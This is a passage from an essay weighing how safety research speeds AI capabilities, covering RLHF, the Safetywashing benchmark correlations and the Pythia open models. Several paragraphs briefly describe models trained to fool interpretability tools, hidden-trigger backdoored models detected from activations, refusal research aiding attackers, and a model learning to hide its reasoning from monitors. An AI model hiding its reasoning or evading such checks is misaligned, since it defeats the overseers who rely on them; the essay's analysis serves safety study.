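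Gated attention is not a second case, because Qiu and colleagues found the best position for the gate by trying many, and explained its success afterwards. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76 in their main comparison, an improvement they could have used without any explanation. Their explanation involves attention sinks, the tendency of models to direct attention to the first token of a text regardless of its content. In the ordinary model, an average of 46.7% of attention went to the first token, and the gate cut this to 4.8%. The explanation may not generalise. When Rizwan and colleagues tested four small models, the strength of the sink and the models' bias towards certain positions in a text varied independently.

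Some companies now want to use interpretability directly in training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire proposes to break down what a model would learn from each example and let developers choose what to keep. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in the style of a pirate would normally get better at arithmetic and also start talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the arithmetic skill and discard the pirate style.

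The company compares this with the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering, and expects it to make training more efficient as well as safer. It says it isn't trying to build superintelligence, and admits that its techniques are at an early stage and mostly handle simple behaviours. But if they work on large models, the same method that teaches a model good conduct would also teach it mathematics from fewer examples. Conjecture asks whether a project could conceivably advance capabilities, and for nearly all of this research the answer would then be yes.

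Goodfire's plan also raises a safety objection unrelated to speed. Developers might want to use interpretability to inspect a finished model for deception, but a model trained against the inspection tools could learn to fool them. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, but calls all such solutions hypothetical. In its own work on false statements, it used a detector to reward the model during training but ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model. The detector could still spot the trained model's false statements afterwards.

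#### The size of the effect

These cases show that spillover happens, but not how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of it. The most detailed public attempt to quantify this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF as a first step towards systems that do what people want, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

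In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, argued that safety research's accidental contributions to capabilities are usually a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed it up. A critic in the comments disagreed, arguing that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

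The two sides were closer than they seemed. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the extra money came to 2–5% of it. The other side accepted a figure of that size and guessed that the money would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. They guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money hastened AGI three to five times as much per dollar as other investment in AI, which would raise the one or two weeks to between three and ten. The critic also saw a small chance of a much larger effect through competition between companies.

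They still disagreed about whether OpenAI needed RLHF. One side thought training on good example conversations would have produced much the same excitement, because most of the appeal came from a free and convenient chat window. Commenters proposed comparing two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, but OpenAI might have trained them on different data. Another commenter cited the erratic first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence of what happens without RLHF, but this relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

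All these figures are guesses, and some come from people defending their own careers. Still, RLHF was probably the most commercially important technique safety researchers had contributed to. If AGI was five years away, losing four weeks would take up about 1.5% of the remaining time, and a typical interpretability paper must take up far less. That is a poor argument for keeping most research secret by default, but a reasonable one for scrutinizing the rare finding that could transform a product.

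#### Telling the two apart beforehand

A laboratory can only withhold dangerous findings if it can recognise them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers researchers a checklist for explaining how a project improves safety more than general capabilities, and how it might hasten those capabilities. It also lists goals that should make researchers suspicious, including efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and following clear instructions. So much work on language models involves at least one of these goals that the list alone would flag nearly all of it, as would a strict reading of Conjecture's "conceivably". But researchers using the checklist must also compare a project's effects on safety and capabilities, which Conjecture's clause on new projects did not require.

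Researchers may not be good at making that comparison by intuition. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how much common safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then checked whether more capable models also ranked higher on the safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer.

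| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
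| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. Developers therefore learn little from several safety benchmarks that they would not learn from an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks these would be, and they gave plausible verbal arguments on both sides for most areas.

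The correlations show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, but they do not measure whether safety research produces more capable models, which was Conjecture's worry. A developer could raise a TruthfulQA score by making a model better informed, which would be capabilities work. But a paper that raised the score in some other way might not help anyone build a stronger model. The negative results are the most useful for a publication policy. More capable models were more sycophantic, so a method that reduces sycophancy at least does something that making models larger does not.

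A better test would have reviewers rate safety papers for spillover when they appear, and have others check two years later which ones the designers of new models had used. If the ratings predicted use no better than chance, internal review like Conjecture's would be withholding papers almost at random.

### Whether open models help safety more than misuse

EleutherAI's best evidence for openness is Pythia, a suite of language models of different sizes that it published in 2023, after it had stopped trying to release the largest public model. It released the models with their training data and 154 snapshots of each: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Researchers can therefore study how a model changes during training without paying to train one.

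Many researchers used Pythia's snapshots, unlike those of GPT-NeoX-20B. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that researchers had used the suite extensively to study how language models learn, what they memorise and how they become biased. It added nine training runs for each of several model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 new snapshots, so that others could tell which results depend on chance. Another group had trained ten models of 7 billion parameters for a similar purpose, but did not make its snapshots public.

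Researchers were still choosing Pythia in October 2026. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines how models learn to turn their internal state into words. Much of this learning happens around the thousandth training step, so the study needed models with many early snapshots. The models also had to share a vocabulary and the order of their training data. Pythia met these conditions. Among newer open models, Olmo 3 had no snapshot between the start and step 1,000, and SmolLM3 had one only every 40,000 steps. The study used OLMo-2, from another open project, to check its results on a different design.

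The openness that helped these researchers is uncommon. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) observes that most leading open models are released as finished weights, with few or no training snapshots. Someone who wants to write scams or look for software weaknesses has no use for a half-trained model and would choose the strongest finished one available. A developer can therefore provide most of the benefit to this kind of research with models too weak to interest a serious attacker. This supports EleutherAI's later practice better than its 2022 wish to give outsiders models as close to the frontier as possible.

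Small, old models have limits as research subjects, though. Many current models, unlike Pythia, split each layer into a set of "experts", sometimes 256 or more, and use only a few of them for each word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this makes a computation harder to trace, because changing one layer can change which experts the later layers choose. Researchers who want to know whether their methods work on today's systems need newer, more capable open models, which are also the most useful to attackers.

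It is also uncertain how much safer any of this research makes AI. Barez and colleagues surveyed interpretability research to find out whether understanding models makes them safer, and concluded that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. Some researchers trained models to misbehave only in special circumstances, so ordinary tests missed the problem, and others then detected it from the models' internal activity. Outsiders can run such checks only on models whose weights they have. But the most detailed methods take too many resources to be practical for the largest models, and tools that work in the laboratory can fail without warning in use.

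The same research can help attackers. If somebody publishes how a model refuses dangerous requests, an attacker with access to the model can look for requests that do not trigger a refusal. Methods for correcting a model's factual errors can insert false claims just as easily. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the harm before publishing detailed studies of safety mechanisms, and sometimes to withhold them. They also recommend that anyone who finds a failure in a deployed model work with its developer to fix it before publishing.

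The survey opposes restricting interpretability research itself, because openness lets independent researchers repeat results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Its defense of openness is unsurprising, since Stella Biderman of EleutherAI was a senior advisor. But it supports keeping certain findings about particular safeguards private, at least until developers have fixed the problem, and publishing the rest. This position differs from both "release the model" and "secret by default".

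Barez and colleagues also raise a hazard that Conjecture's policy does not cover. A sufficiently capable model might learn from published interpretability methods how to hide its reasoning from those methods. If so, a laboratory might have reason to keep its best methods for detecting deception out of future training data, even if they would not help anyone build a stronger model. Barez and colleagues present this as a possibility and report no case of it.

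Chain-of-thought prompting also complicates the argument for release. The lack of disasters after GPT-3 had reassured EleutherAI, but GPT-3 had abilities that most researchers did not notice for a year and a half, and Matuschak concludes that developers may be unable to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release. A company that offers a model through an interface can add restrictions when users discover something dangerous, but a developer that has published the weights cannot get them back, and every later improvement in technique applies to the copies people already have.

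A developer could release a model openly and still reduce this risk by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker who removed the model's safeguards would then have less access to that material, but could still train the model on it or supply some of it in a prompt. Filtering suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. It suits computer security less well, because the knowledge that helps people break into systems also helps them write secure ones. Filtering would not address Conjecture's main fear, since a competitor could learn just as much about how to train models from a filtered model.

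Counting known cases will not settle whether releasing models does more good than harm. Researchers who use Pythia name it in their papers, while people who misuse a downloaded model have strong reasons to hide it, so the known cases are skewed in favour of openness. EleutherAI's claim that the most dangerous 1% of actors cause nearly all the damage is similarly hard to check, because it is about people who do not report what they do.

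An experiment could provide better evidence by having testers of varying skill attempt the same harmful tasks in a controlled setting, some with open weights, some with only a commercial interface, and some with neither. If open weights helped only the most skilled testers, that would support EleutherAI's view that withholding them mostly deprives everybody else. If they helped beginners most, the volunteers who released weights in 2021 underestimated the risk of misuse.
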